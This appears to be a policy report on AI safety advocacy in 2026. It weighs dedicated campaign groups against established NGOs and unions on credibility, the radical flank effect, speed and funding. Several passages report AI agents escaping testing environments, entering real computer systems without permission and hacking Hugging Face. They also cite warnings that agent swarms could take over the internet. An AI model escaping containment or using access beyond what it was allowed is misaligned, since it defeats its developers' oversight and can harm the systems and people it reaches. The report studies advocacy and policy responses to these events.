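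The events of September are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a co-ordinated slowdown. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and few people have more technical knowledge or better access to officials than these four.

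Within days, Trump rejected the executives' call to slow down AI. He told reporters at his Irish resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and the next day he called the executives' warnings a hoax. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected that the companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals.

PauseAI can fairly say that expert warnings weren't enough, but that doesn't show a larger movement would have succeeded. Trump's main stated reason was competition with China, which protests in American cities would not end, and he cannot run for another term. Sacks's suspicion is a reason to have messengers who don't work for AI companies, but independent experts could fill that role just as well as unions.

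The events of September were not a fair test of Leicht's strategy either. Leicht recommends quiet negotiation, whereas Amodei published a long essay and his rivals endorsed it in public, so the appeal became front-page news.

A better example for Leicht came earlier in the year, when Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, alarmed banks, which contacted the US Treasury. Although the administration had promised to leave AI alone and no popular movement had asked it to act, it went on to restrict several new models, and Anthropic had to suspend two of them for weeks. In *how AI becomes a political crisis*, a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht says that alarm among senior officials may be all that good safety policy needs.

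He also admits that the resulting rules address only one danger. Giving defenders early access to a model helps them repair software, but it would do little against a model that could design new diseases. Officials can evidently act without public pressure when a specific danger frightens them, though they may then overlook the others.

### Whether anyone can steer a movement

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks a diverse movement can stay coherent. She told Transformer that climate groups use very different tactics but agree on the goal of limiting warming, and that groups worried about AI might find a common goal if they met regularly. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects well-meaning people with a poor understanding of the problem to overwhelm any such alliance. He gives the dispute over data centres' water use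 as an example.

Public opinion makes Nguyen's worry more plausible. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that the dangers to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Extinction came last in every demographic group. An organizer who wants a large movement soon will therefore recruit many people who join because of concerns other than extinction.

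Those people may also want a different kind of halt. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht points out that a worker who fears losing her job wants companies to stop putting AI into workplaces. She might be satisfied if AI companies kept their new models to themselves, but someone who fears superintelligence would be horrified. A coalition could campaign for a "pause" for months without noticing this difference, then split when a legislature offered one version without the other.

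PauseAI says it has planned for this problem. It binds national groups to its charter, refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence, and runs a campaign on jobs meant to lead people towards the larger danger. Da Rui and Fournes report that at the assembly closing the London march of February 2026, people who had come because of AI's present harms ended up supporting a pause. That is encouraging, but they are describing their own event, and people who stay for an assembly are probably more open to persuasion than most.

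By late 2026 the results were mixed. The October marchers asked for different things in different cities, much as Leicht had predicted, but the groups that sued in November still wanted a halt to new models. The demand has also changed from a six-month pause in 2023 to a conditional ban on superintelligence, with no obvious split. But changing it was easy because most supporters of those appeals had only signed a letter, and no mass organization has yet had to ask its members to give up a slogan.

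### Whether the public would mobilize anyway

If people would organize against AI without help from specialists, specialists can decide only whether to take part in the movement, not whether it exists.

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass AI legislation regardless, and that the organized groups that take part will shape it. If people who worry about superintelligence don't take part, the law will leave out their concern.

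Leicht partly agrees. He thinks Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have turned against AI anyway, because they already saw powerful corporations as a threat. In his account, AI safety advocates got them interested sooner and influenced their language, but the two still produced a bill he considers incoherent. He would have preferred to offer them workable ideas on jobs and redistribution. McCoy and Leicht both want specialists to prepare for a public fight, but they differ over whether to hasten it.

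The spread of opposition to data centres supports the view that people would have mobilized anyway. By September 2026 it had become a campaign issue for candidates in both parties, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Residents can object to a building near a school without having any view on superintelligence. But local opposition can also grow without becoming a demand to limit frontier models. Marchers in the October walkout did make that demand in many cities, but they had a dedicated organizer, Irreplaceable. Because Irreplaceable appealed to people who were already angry, nobody knows how many of them would have marched without one.

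Amodei's essay doesn't settle the matter either, because he may have acted because of his employees, the recent escapes by AI agents, public hostility or, as Sacks alleged, fear of lawsuits. The essay did prompt some politicians to take public positions. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a full pause on self-improving AI, while Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, wanted a meeting with the industry about safeguards and told people not to panic.

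Before the midterm elections, Leicht predicted that both parties would study the results and enter 2027 convinced they had to do something about AI. If he is right, the quiet period he wanted to last at least until the 2028 presidential election will end more than a year early.

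## Whom the public and lawmakers believe

Leicht's fear that protesters will discredit the experts is part of a wider dispute about credibility. Advocates of every approach say their messengers are the credible ones, but they have different qualities in mind. A speaker might understand how AI systems work (expertise), have no stake in the outcome (independence), or speak for a large number of people (representativeness). Very few organizations have all three, and a senator worried about re-election may care about a different one than a senator trying to understand a bill.

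### Expertise, independence and representativeness

Dedicated organizations have more expertise in frontier AI than established NGOs, and lawmakers seem to want it. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes writes that politicians and journalists know how little they understand the technology, and that strangers who offer to brief them succeed surprisingly often. Fournes was trying to recruit volunteers, so he had a reason to sound hopeful, but ControlAI's experience in Westminster supports his claim.

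Established groups have a different kind of expertise. A nurses' union knows what happens when a hospital introduces an AI system on a ward, and a teachers' union knows how chatbots affect homework. That knowledge is valuable in debates about today's products, but it won't help anyone judge whether the next model could escape its developers' control.

Independence is harder to judge. Company scientists know the most about frontier models, but they are paid to build them, and David Sacks dismissed the executives' warnings of September 2026 for roughly that reason. A union wants to protect its members' jobs, so a legislator can treat its alarm about AI as a bargaining position. Public Citizen takes no money from corporations or governments, so it is less open to suspicion of self-interest.

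Jacob Coxon, who may have been the most convincing messenger of 2026, belonged to neither an established NGO nor a dedicated campaign organization. Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning got more than 100 million views on X in a day and, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, broke through "in a way nothing else ever has". Experts had said much the same for years, but Coxon was hard to accuse of marketing because he had worked at two of the companies and gave up a job to say it.

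Critics say that dedicated groups are compromised by money from technology donors and from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI among the worst dangers. Musk, who now has his own AI laboratory, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The critics argue that the donors want to hold back competitors, or that a small wealthy circle has paid for the appearance of public concern. Supporters reply that the groups ask for limits on every developer, including Musk's company, and that PauseAI has relied mostly on volunteers. They can also point to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who favour stricter AI rules and that started with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, according to Transformer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised it $50 million,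 but he is reportedly withdrawing his support after a backlash (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). These replies answer the charge of a hidden commercial motive well, but they do less to answer the charge of dependence, because an organization with one main donor can't easily contradict that donor.

Established groups are clearly more representative than dedicated organizations, but perhaps less so than their size suggests, because most leaders who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration hadn't asked their members first.

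### Surveys of trust

Pollsters have mostly asked about trust in general or trust in companies that build AI, and much less often about whom people would believe on AI's dangers.

In November 2023, the public relations firm Edelman asked more than 32,000 people in 28 countries how far they trusted various people to tell the truth about new innovations and technologies. Scientists and "someone like me" came first with 74 percent each, followed by representatives of NGOs with about half and government leaders with 45 percent. These results suggest that a scientist would be a more trusted messenger than a charity, but Edelman asked about technology in general rather than AI, and its business is advising companies.

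Gallup asks about 1,000 American adults each year to rate the honesty and ethical standards of people in different occupations. In December 2024, 76 percent rated nurses high or very high, compared with 61 percent for grade-school teachers and 30 percent for clergy. These ratings are encouraging for campaigners who hope to work with National Nurses United or the American Federation of Teachers, and less so for outreach to churches. However, respondents were rating people in these occupations, not the organizations that represent them. A person can trust the nurse at her clinic without trusting what a nurses' union says about superintelligence.

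Distrust of the companies is better documented. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59 percent had little or none. Transformer reports that 72 percent of people surveyed in Britain told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. People who distrust AI companies and want regulation might listen to the companies' critics, but these surveys don't show which critics they would listen to.

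### Testing the messenger

In a classic 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss separated the effect of the messenger from that of the message by giving students identical articles credited to different sources. Some students read that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across several topics, a net 23 percent of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7 percent when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, apparently because the students remembered the claim better than who had made it. If that also holds for AI, a respected NGO's name might help much more on the day of a vote than over a long campaign.

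Recent work on AI has varied the text rather than its source. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that describing AI in human terms had negligible immediate effects on readers' opinions, while explicitly risk-focused material changed them within one session. So a warning can have some effect whoever delivers it, which is mildly encouraging for little-known organizations.

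To compare the two kinds of organization, researchers could give participants the same short statement on the dangers of frontier AI and change only the name at the top. Some would read that it came from an established group, such as a nurses' union or a human rights organization, and others that it came from a dedicated group such as ControlAI, with a sentence explaining who the group is. Half of the participants in each set would see a request for mandatory safety testing and half a request for a moratorium. The researchers would ask whether participants believed the warning, supported the request and would write to a representative, then ask again a month later. They would also ask what participants now thought of the organization, since a radical request might damage its reputation.

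Differences between messengers may be small, perhaps a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). To detect a difference that size reliably, such a study would need about 800 people per version, or 3,200 for all four. There are too few lawmakers for a study this large, but researchers could send their offices identical meeting requests under different names and count the acceptances.

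### The lockdown at OpenAI

A group's reputation also depends on what other groups do. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an internal alert about an activist linked to Stop AI, a small organization that uses civil disobedience against AI companies. The activist had allegedly expressed interest in physically harming OpenAI's employees and may have tried to acquire weapons, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. OpenAI told staff to remove their badges when leaving the building and not to wear clothes with its logo.

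Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence. PauseAI already forbade its members to do anything illegal, whereas Stop AI protesters had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. But *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) recounts that Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, met another founder through PauseAI, and that they bonded over the direct action PauseAI doesn't allow. Reichstadter later went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters.

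Stop AI also had serious internal conflict. A co-founder disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and he was still missing in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home that month, reporters again questioned both organizations. Stop AI replied that it had removed both founders in 2025 and that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism".

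Statements like these may satisfy people who can already tell the groups apart. But the Techdirt article extended its criticism beyond Stop AI by connecting the alleged threat to "doomer" rhetoric in general, meaning talk of AI killing everyone. That would include the Future of Life Institute and many professors.

Prominent scientists can avoid the problem by staying away from protest groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is among the most cited researchers in the field. When a commenter compared PauseAI's list of supporters unfavourably with those of other groups, Fournes replied that people like Bengio "deliberately keep some distance" from its advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. He added that PauseAI had a smaller budget and network than the Future of Life Institute. This is only Fournes's account of Bengio's motives, but it is consistent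 with Bengio's decision to sign the institute's letters of 2023 and 2025. Bengio is apparently willing to support a radical demand when it comes from an institute rather than a protest group.

### Two studies of the radical flank effect

Some activists think that a disreputable group can help a respectable one. The radical flank effect is the change that a more radical group causes in support for moderate groups with a similar aim. It is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public associates them with the radicals.

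*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two campaign groups, one after the other. The researchers independently varied whether the first group's agenda and tactics were moderate or radical. The second group was always moderate, and its description never changed.

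The first experiment was about animal rights. The first group's moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and its radical tactics were blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocating violence. In the second experiment, which was about climate change, the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

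In both experiments, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second:

| Average support for the moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment | 69.31 | 73.15 |

The two experiments used different scales, but both differences were about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the climate experiment, participants were also slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. Simpson and colleagues attribute the result to contrast. After reading about radical tactics, people saw a peaceful demonstration as less radical, identified more with the demonstrators and so supported them more. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers found no sign that the radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

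Radical tactics helped the moderate group but reduced support for the radical group. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group was 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it used moderate ones. A radical agenda reduced its support more, to 2.53 from 4.46 with a moderate agenda, and did almost nothing for the moderate group.

As that last result shows, a very strong demand didn't make weaker ones look sensible in these experiments, though advocates of a ban commonly argue that it does. If the same is true of AI, ControlAI's call for a worldwide ban won't by itself make a union's request for safety testing more popular.

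The other study, published in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), examined real protests. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which knew the dates in advance, used the polling company YouGov to survey 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again after the protests.

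Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the survey, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and identify with it more. James Ozden, a co-author, described this to Grist as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

Unlike the experiments, the survey could have been skewed by the COP27 climate summit, which ran from 6 to 18 November and whose news coverage could have made people friendlier to any environmental group. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which the summit should have raised too. This weakens the objection, but people who followed the news closely during the summit may have heard more about both organizations. Asking about the two groups together may also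 have sharpened the contrast between them. The studies aren't entirely independent, since Brent Simpson worked on both.

Support for Friends of the Earth also doesn't necessarily mean support for its goals. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could easily be due to chance. There were signs of polarization, with people who already disliked climate groups moving further away from them.

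Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two more experiments in *The Radical Flank*, on university catering and on fracking, and the results differed. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property lowered support for the cause itself. Newer climate studies found less harm to the cause. A sample of 511 British people thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but there was no evidence that they turned against the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In experiments described by the University of Copenhagen (2025), people who read about a Danish motorway blockade or an interrupted snooker match were as concerned about the climate as those who hadn't. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental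 activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reaches a slightly more favourable conclusion from a random sample of 100 British news articles, though the results are preliminary.

### Whether PauseAI could gain from Stop AI

PauseAI could gain from Stop AI, as Friends of the Earth seems to have gained from Just Stop Oil, only if the public knew that PauseAI and Stop AI were different organizations. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about fifty years, and 87 percent of those surveyed had heard of Just Stop Oil before the motorway protests began. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. PauseAI and Stop AI are both small and recent, and many people would struggle to tell them apart by name.

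Opponents of the movement have a reason to keep the public from distinguishing its radicals from its moderates. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if the public comes to see them as one group. Opponents may already be attempting something like this. Obsolete reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected an account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, the sister organization of Leading the Future. Two weeks before the attack on Altman, the account had posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. If the connection is real, an industry-backed group had ties to an account that made the group's critics look violent.

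To benefit, PauseAI would also have to be seen as the moderate group. In both experiments, the group that benefited had a mild goal, such as better public understanding of climate change. PauseAI's tactics are moderate, but it wants to halt the development of an entire technology. A teachers' union that asks for safety rules is more like the moderate group, so established organizations might get most of any benefit.

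Even they might not benefit much from Stop AI, whose agenda and tactics are both radical. When the radical group in the animal rights experiment had a moderate agenda, its tactics raised support for the other group by 0.42 points, but when its agenda was radical too, the gain was only 0.05. In the climate experiment the corresponding gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. These differences could be due to chance, but if anything they suggest that radical tactics help other groups less when the agenda is also radical.

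Real violence may do moderates more harm. The fictional activists threw stones and the moderates still benefited, but nobody had to read about a real victim for weeks. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can bring down a whole movement because people come to see all of it as tarnished. She contrasts this with Insulate Britain's road blockades, which were unpopular. According to her organization's research, they drew so much attention to home insulation that more moderate groups could make progress on it. The AI movement's nearest equivalent to those blockades is probably the two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026, when police removed 13 students, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. Surveying people before and after the next such protest would be more informative than arguing further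 about Just Stop Oil.

### The authority trap

An advocate who finds all this too risky may prefer to rely on the reputation of a famous NGO. In *The Authority Trap* (2017), the political scientists Sarah Stroup and Wendy Wong give a reason to doubt that this will work for a radical demand. They find that only a few international NGOs have real authority, meaning that governments, companies and other NGOs regularly defer to them.

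These audiences want different things. A government may stop inviting an NGO that attacks its security policy, and a company may end a partnership with an NGO that wants it shut down. The leading NGOs tend to ask for changes that every audience can accept, so that all of them keep listening. Stroup and Wong call the results "vanilla victories". The most credible organizations are therefore the least free to use their credibility for an unpopular cause. A little-known group has less to lose and can demand much more, but few powerful people pay attention to it.

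Advocates who hope a gatekeeper will legitimize their issue therefore have to consider which version of the issue it would adopt. A famous NGO that agrees to work on frontier AI might ask for independent testing or whistleblower protections, since governments and some companies already accept those. Its credibility would then help a campaign for testing, but it is doubtful that any of that credibility would carry over to a campaign for a moratorium.

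Human Rights Watch is the obvious counterexample. It has as much authority as almost any NGO, yet in 2012 it called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons. But hardly anyone had such weapons then, so the demand didn't threaten any company's main product or any weapon that armies relied on. A moratorium on frontier AI, by contrast, would affect some of the richest companies in the world and a technology that the US government considers vital to competing with China.

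Stroup and Wong's argument probably applies less to unions and national consumer groups. A union's power comes from its members, who can vote and strike, and it can keep them without the goodwill of technology companies. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs now suing the AI companies, has spent decades suing people rather than seeking their favor. For a demand as strong as a moratorium, an organization used to making enemies may be a more realistic partner than one that every government is happy to meet.

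## How fast each course works and how long it lasts

Even a union willing to make enemies can't help a campaign much if it joins after governments have decided. In late 2026 Geoffrey Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act on AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. On that timetable, an advocate can't spend two years persuading a church to join. But if Hinton is too pessimistic, the decisive vote may come in the 2030s, and a group founded in a hurry today may have closed by then.

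### Three measures of speed

Speed can mean the time until somebody campaigns, until the campaign reaches many people, or until it influences a decision. Dedicated groups are clearly faster by the first measure. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, describes the first protest by PauseAI's British group, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Alistair Stewart organized it, and Joseph Miller was the only other person who came. But they could start at once, while academics waited eight years for Human Rights Watch to take up autonomous weapons.

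PauseAI took much longer to reach many people. Its London march of February 2026, almost three years later, drew a little over 300 people. In September, tens of thousands signed up to the British campaign within days. Miller, now its director, said growth had been steady until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Signing up is much easier than marching, and the next London march, in November, still drew only hundreds, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. An established group already has an audience. Ekō could email a petition to millions of members on the day it decided to run it, though many presumably never opened the email.

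It is harder to say whether established NGOs or dedicated organizations influence decisions faster, because it depends on when one starts counting. Governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons within about a year of Human Rights Watch's report, but nine years after academics first raised the problem. ControlAI needed about two years from its first approaches to parliamentarians to get a bill introduced. Neither campaign has yet won a binding rule.

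Some politicians need little persuading. Senator Bernie Sanders already wanted to regulate AI when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, and the news gave him an occasion to act. He promised a bill to pause AI development the next day, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports, and introduced it the same month. An organization can influence what goes into such a bill if it has already briefed the politician, but probably not if it asks for a first meeting the week the news breaks.

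### What slows each kind of organization

Large NGOs commonly plan several years ahead and set their budgets annually, so a proposal that arrives in February may get no money until the following January. An NGO's board may meet only four times a year, and it will want to discuss anything that could upset donors. The American Federation of Teachers holds its convention every two years, although its elected leaders can act in between. Many grants are earmarked, so a charity cannot spend money given for refugees on an AI specialist. A war or famine can take staff away from any new subject.

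These delays matter most when an organization is setting up a standing programme. A director can sign a joint letter in an afternoon if it fits the organization's existing policy. Public Citizen and its partners sued the AI companies about nine weeks after Coxon resigned, which is fast for a lawsuit, but Public Citizen already had an AI programme.

The founders of a new group don't need anyone's approval, but they have to find a first donor and persuade good people to leave secure jobs for an organization that might not last. Registration can take months, though in the United States an existing charity can often receive donations on the group's behalf in the meantime. Gaining recognition usually takes longest, as ControlAI found with its first British signatories.

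### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for this report, illustrates how an early start trades off against a large audience.

Suppose that a government will decide on a limit on frontier AI in T months. An advocate has enough money either to court one established organization or to found a new one. Courting succeeds with probability p. If it does, the organization begins to campaign after a delay of d months and then reaches R people a month. On average, persuasion therefore yields this many contacts before the decision:

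p × R × (T − d)

A contact here means one person reached in one month, so the same person can count several times. A new group needs m months to start and then reaches r people a month, which yields:

r × (T − m)

Both courses cost the same, and neither produces anything before its delay is over. They yield equal amounts when the chance of adoption is:

p = [r × (T − m)] ÷ [R × (T − d)]

Persuasion is the better choice if the advocate thinks the real chance exceeds this break-even value. In a hypothetical case, the established organization reaches 100,000 people a month after a 12-month delay, and the new group reaches 20,000 a month after 3 months.

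| Months until the decision | Contacts if the established organization adopts | Contacts from the new group | Break-even chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 180,000 | None |
| 18 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 50% |
| 60 | 4,800,000 | 1,140,000 | 24% |

If the decision is less than about 14 months away, the new group does better even when adoption is certain. With a later decision, the delays matter less and the break-even chance falls towards 20 percent, the ratio of the two audiences. Someone who shares Hinton's view should therefore found a dedicated group or fund an existing one. An existing group has no start-up time, which raises the break-even chance at 18 months to 60 percent.

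Neither course helps with a decision only weeks away. At the end of November 2026, members of Congress were negotiating whether to add three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to defence legislation that had to pass by year's end, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Only organizations that already had staff and contacts in Washington could hope to affect those negotiations.

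The result depends heavily on how much larger the established organization's audience is. If it reached a million people a month, fifty times as many as the new group, the break-even chance at 18 months would be 5 percent. That would favour persuasion in most cases, but persuasion would still yield nothing within a year.

The formula also counts every contact equally, although a nurse may listen more to her own union than to strangers, and a letter in the month before a vote probably has more effect than one a year earlier. It assumes that the established organization keeps the original demand and that the new group survives. If half of all new groups failed before reaching anyone, the five-year break-even chance would halve, to 12 percent.

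Advocates can also approach several organizations. If four of them each had an independent 20 percent chance of agreeing, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one would agree. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, though, because some would wait to see what a gatekeeper did. A new group can also spend its first year trying to persuade established ones, so advocates don't have to choose between the two courses.

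### How the shocks of 2026 shortened the delay

Shocking news can shorten the delay, because a director can take an urgent subject to the board without waiting for the next plan. Several such shocks came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers on 14 September.

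Political leaders also acted before most NGOs. Twenty-two of them, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, called on 21 September for mandatory testing and asked UN members to explore a new institution for frontier AI. Their call was not binding, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not join it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). On 29 September, the civil society groups asked for a moratorium, three weeks after Coxon's resignation and more than two months after the first incident.

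Dedicated groups generally reacted faster. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute took three days to answer the 22 leaders. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and co-ordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

Encode had been involved even earlier. Together with another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, it supported the AI employees' appeal of 28 July, which came within two weeks of the first disclosure. Anthropic linked the appeal to the company's own June research on AI systems that improve themselves, so it may not have been a response to the incident. But Amodei was among the signatories, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. So a dedicated group had backed an appeal that put him on record in favour of tools for a slowdown, about six weeks before his essay. This suggests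 that advocates may sometimes help to prepare a shock, even though they can't control when it happens.

### Türk's letter

Türk's office had worked on AI long before September. Sharma's *UN rights chief* (2026) reports that Türk warned in India in February about inequality, bias and real-world harm. On 18 June his office published a study of what human rights law requires of states throughout an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

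His emphasis changed after the summer's incidents. On 7 September he told the UN Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". When reporters asked what he meant, his spokeswoman referred to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity*.

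The letter followed a week later. Türk had already said on 7 September that he would write to AI companies in the coming days, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay therefore didn't prompt the letter, though AFP's coverage of them together could easily suggest they did. At most, these later events affected what he wrote and how many people noticed.

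In the letter he asked companies to share what they had learned from safety incidents, monitor their models' behaviour automatically, and limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build better ones) until researchers had made it safe. He called co-operation within the industry an "urgently needed first step" but "nowhere near sufficient", so he asked governments to make companies report serious incidents and to let an independent body investigate them with full access. He also said humans must remain responsible for what AI agents do. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* sets out these demands in detail. They are strong for a UN official but fall short of a general moratorium.

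Türk cannot make any government comply. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that the Human Rights Council can't bind states either. Türk's letter was probably more useful to people inside human rights organizations who wanted to work on the risk of extinction, because they could now tell a sceptical board that the UN's most senior human rights official considered it part of human rights work.

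### Earlier courting or the shocks

The shocks contributed to the NGOs' action in September, but they don't seem to have been the only cause. The Next Web observes that until the summer, advocates of red lines had to extrapolate from existing systems, but afterwards they could cite incident reports. That weakened the objection that the whole subject was science fiction. Near the start of their statement, the groups that called for the moratorium also cited AI developers' own admission that development must slow down.

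But the same groups said in the text published by Media Rights Agenda that they had documented AI's harms for years. Other established bodies had also acted before any agent escaped. Unions and faith groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March. Later that month, a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government warned in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) that the gap in governance was "becoming a crisis". In June a UN scientific panel said that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

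Earlier work probably helps explain which groups were ready, and the shocks probably explain why so many of them acted in the same few weeks. The shocks may also have led groups to demand more, since the September groups asked for more than the declaration's supporters had in March. But the two sets of organizations were different, which may account for some of that change.

Dedicated organizations can't take credit for all of the earlier work either. Many of the September signatories came to the subject through their own campaigns on digital rights, labour rights or weapons. A better test would be whether groups that dedicated organizations had approached before July signed more often than similar groups that nobody had approached. The Future of Life Institute and others presumably know whom they approached, but haven't published such a comparison.

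In the illustrative calculation, a shock that cut the delay from 12 months to 2 would lower the break-even chance at 18 months from 50 to 19 percent. But PauseAI's sudden growth suggests that shocks also help dedicated groups find an audience. If the same shock doubled the new group's reach, the break-even chance would fall only to 38 percent. So on these numbers shocks still favour persuasion, but less than if they only shortened the delay.

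### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

An organization can only use a shock if it still exists when the shock comes. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI, closed in 2025 after about two years. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, drafted a bill that would have required licences and independent audits for the most powerful systems, and persuaded three offices to strengthen their own draft bills. They admitted that they didn't really know how much difference this work had made.

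The centre says it closed because it ran out of money, which its former staff attribute to both internal and external causes. It had hired too quickly, which left some people in unsuitable jobs and the team short of technical expertise. Trying to shorten the start-up time can evidently cause problems later. The centre's leaders also disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early.

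The former staff also blame donors, who they think held advocacy to too high a standard. Grantmakers worried that a clumsy group might make AI a partisan issue or use up officials' limited attention. Many grantmakers had research backgrounds and found research easier to judge. By one rough estimate from inside the centre, direct advocacy received about $20 million of the $800 million that donors spent on AI safety each year. American tax law further limits funding, because donors can't deduct gifts to organizations that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't fund them at all.

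The centre's staff lost their jobs, so they have an obvious reason to blame the funders. But they concede a lot in this account, including that the centre's own mistakes probably mattered more than they had first believed. Their account also fits with the Future of Life Institute's dependence on one donor and PauseAI's shortage of cash. The field of dedicated groups can grow even when one refused grant could close any group in it.

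The centre's staff had expected their relationships in Congress to prove useful at some critical moment. That moment may well have come in September 2026, when members of Congress suddenly wanted to talk about superintelligence, but by then the centre no longer existed. One employee had assembled its internal documents for a successor, and ControlAI has also been briefing Congress, so the work continued. But other people had to introduce themselves to many of the same offices.

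### When funding or coverage falls

An established organization rarely closes because one issue has lost its funding. It is more likely to end the project, reassign the staff and leave the policy statement on its website, so outsiders may not notice that its active support has ended. It can return to the issue fairly easily because its board has already agreed on a position, but the person who understood the issue may have left by then.

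Some established groups persist through years of disappointing results. Human Rights Watch has worked on autonomous weapons for fourteen years, but it led that campaign, which fitted the work of its arms specialists. A press freedom group that signed one statement on frontier AI has done much less work on the issue and would lose little by moving on.

The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would require, and then loses interest, usually without solving it. He added that the institutions and programmes created while attention is high often survive and keep some influence. If he was right, advocates should use a period of high attention to get permanent jobs and budgets inside established groups, since more signatures will matter little once attention fades.

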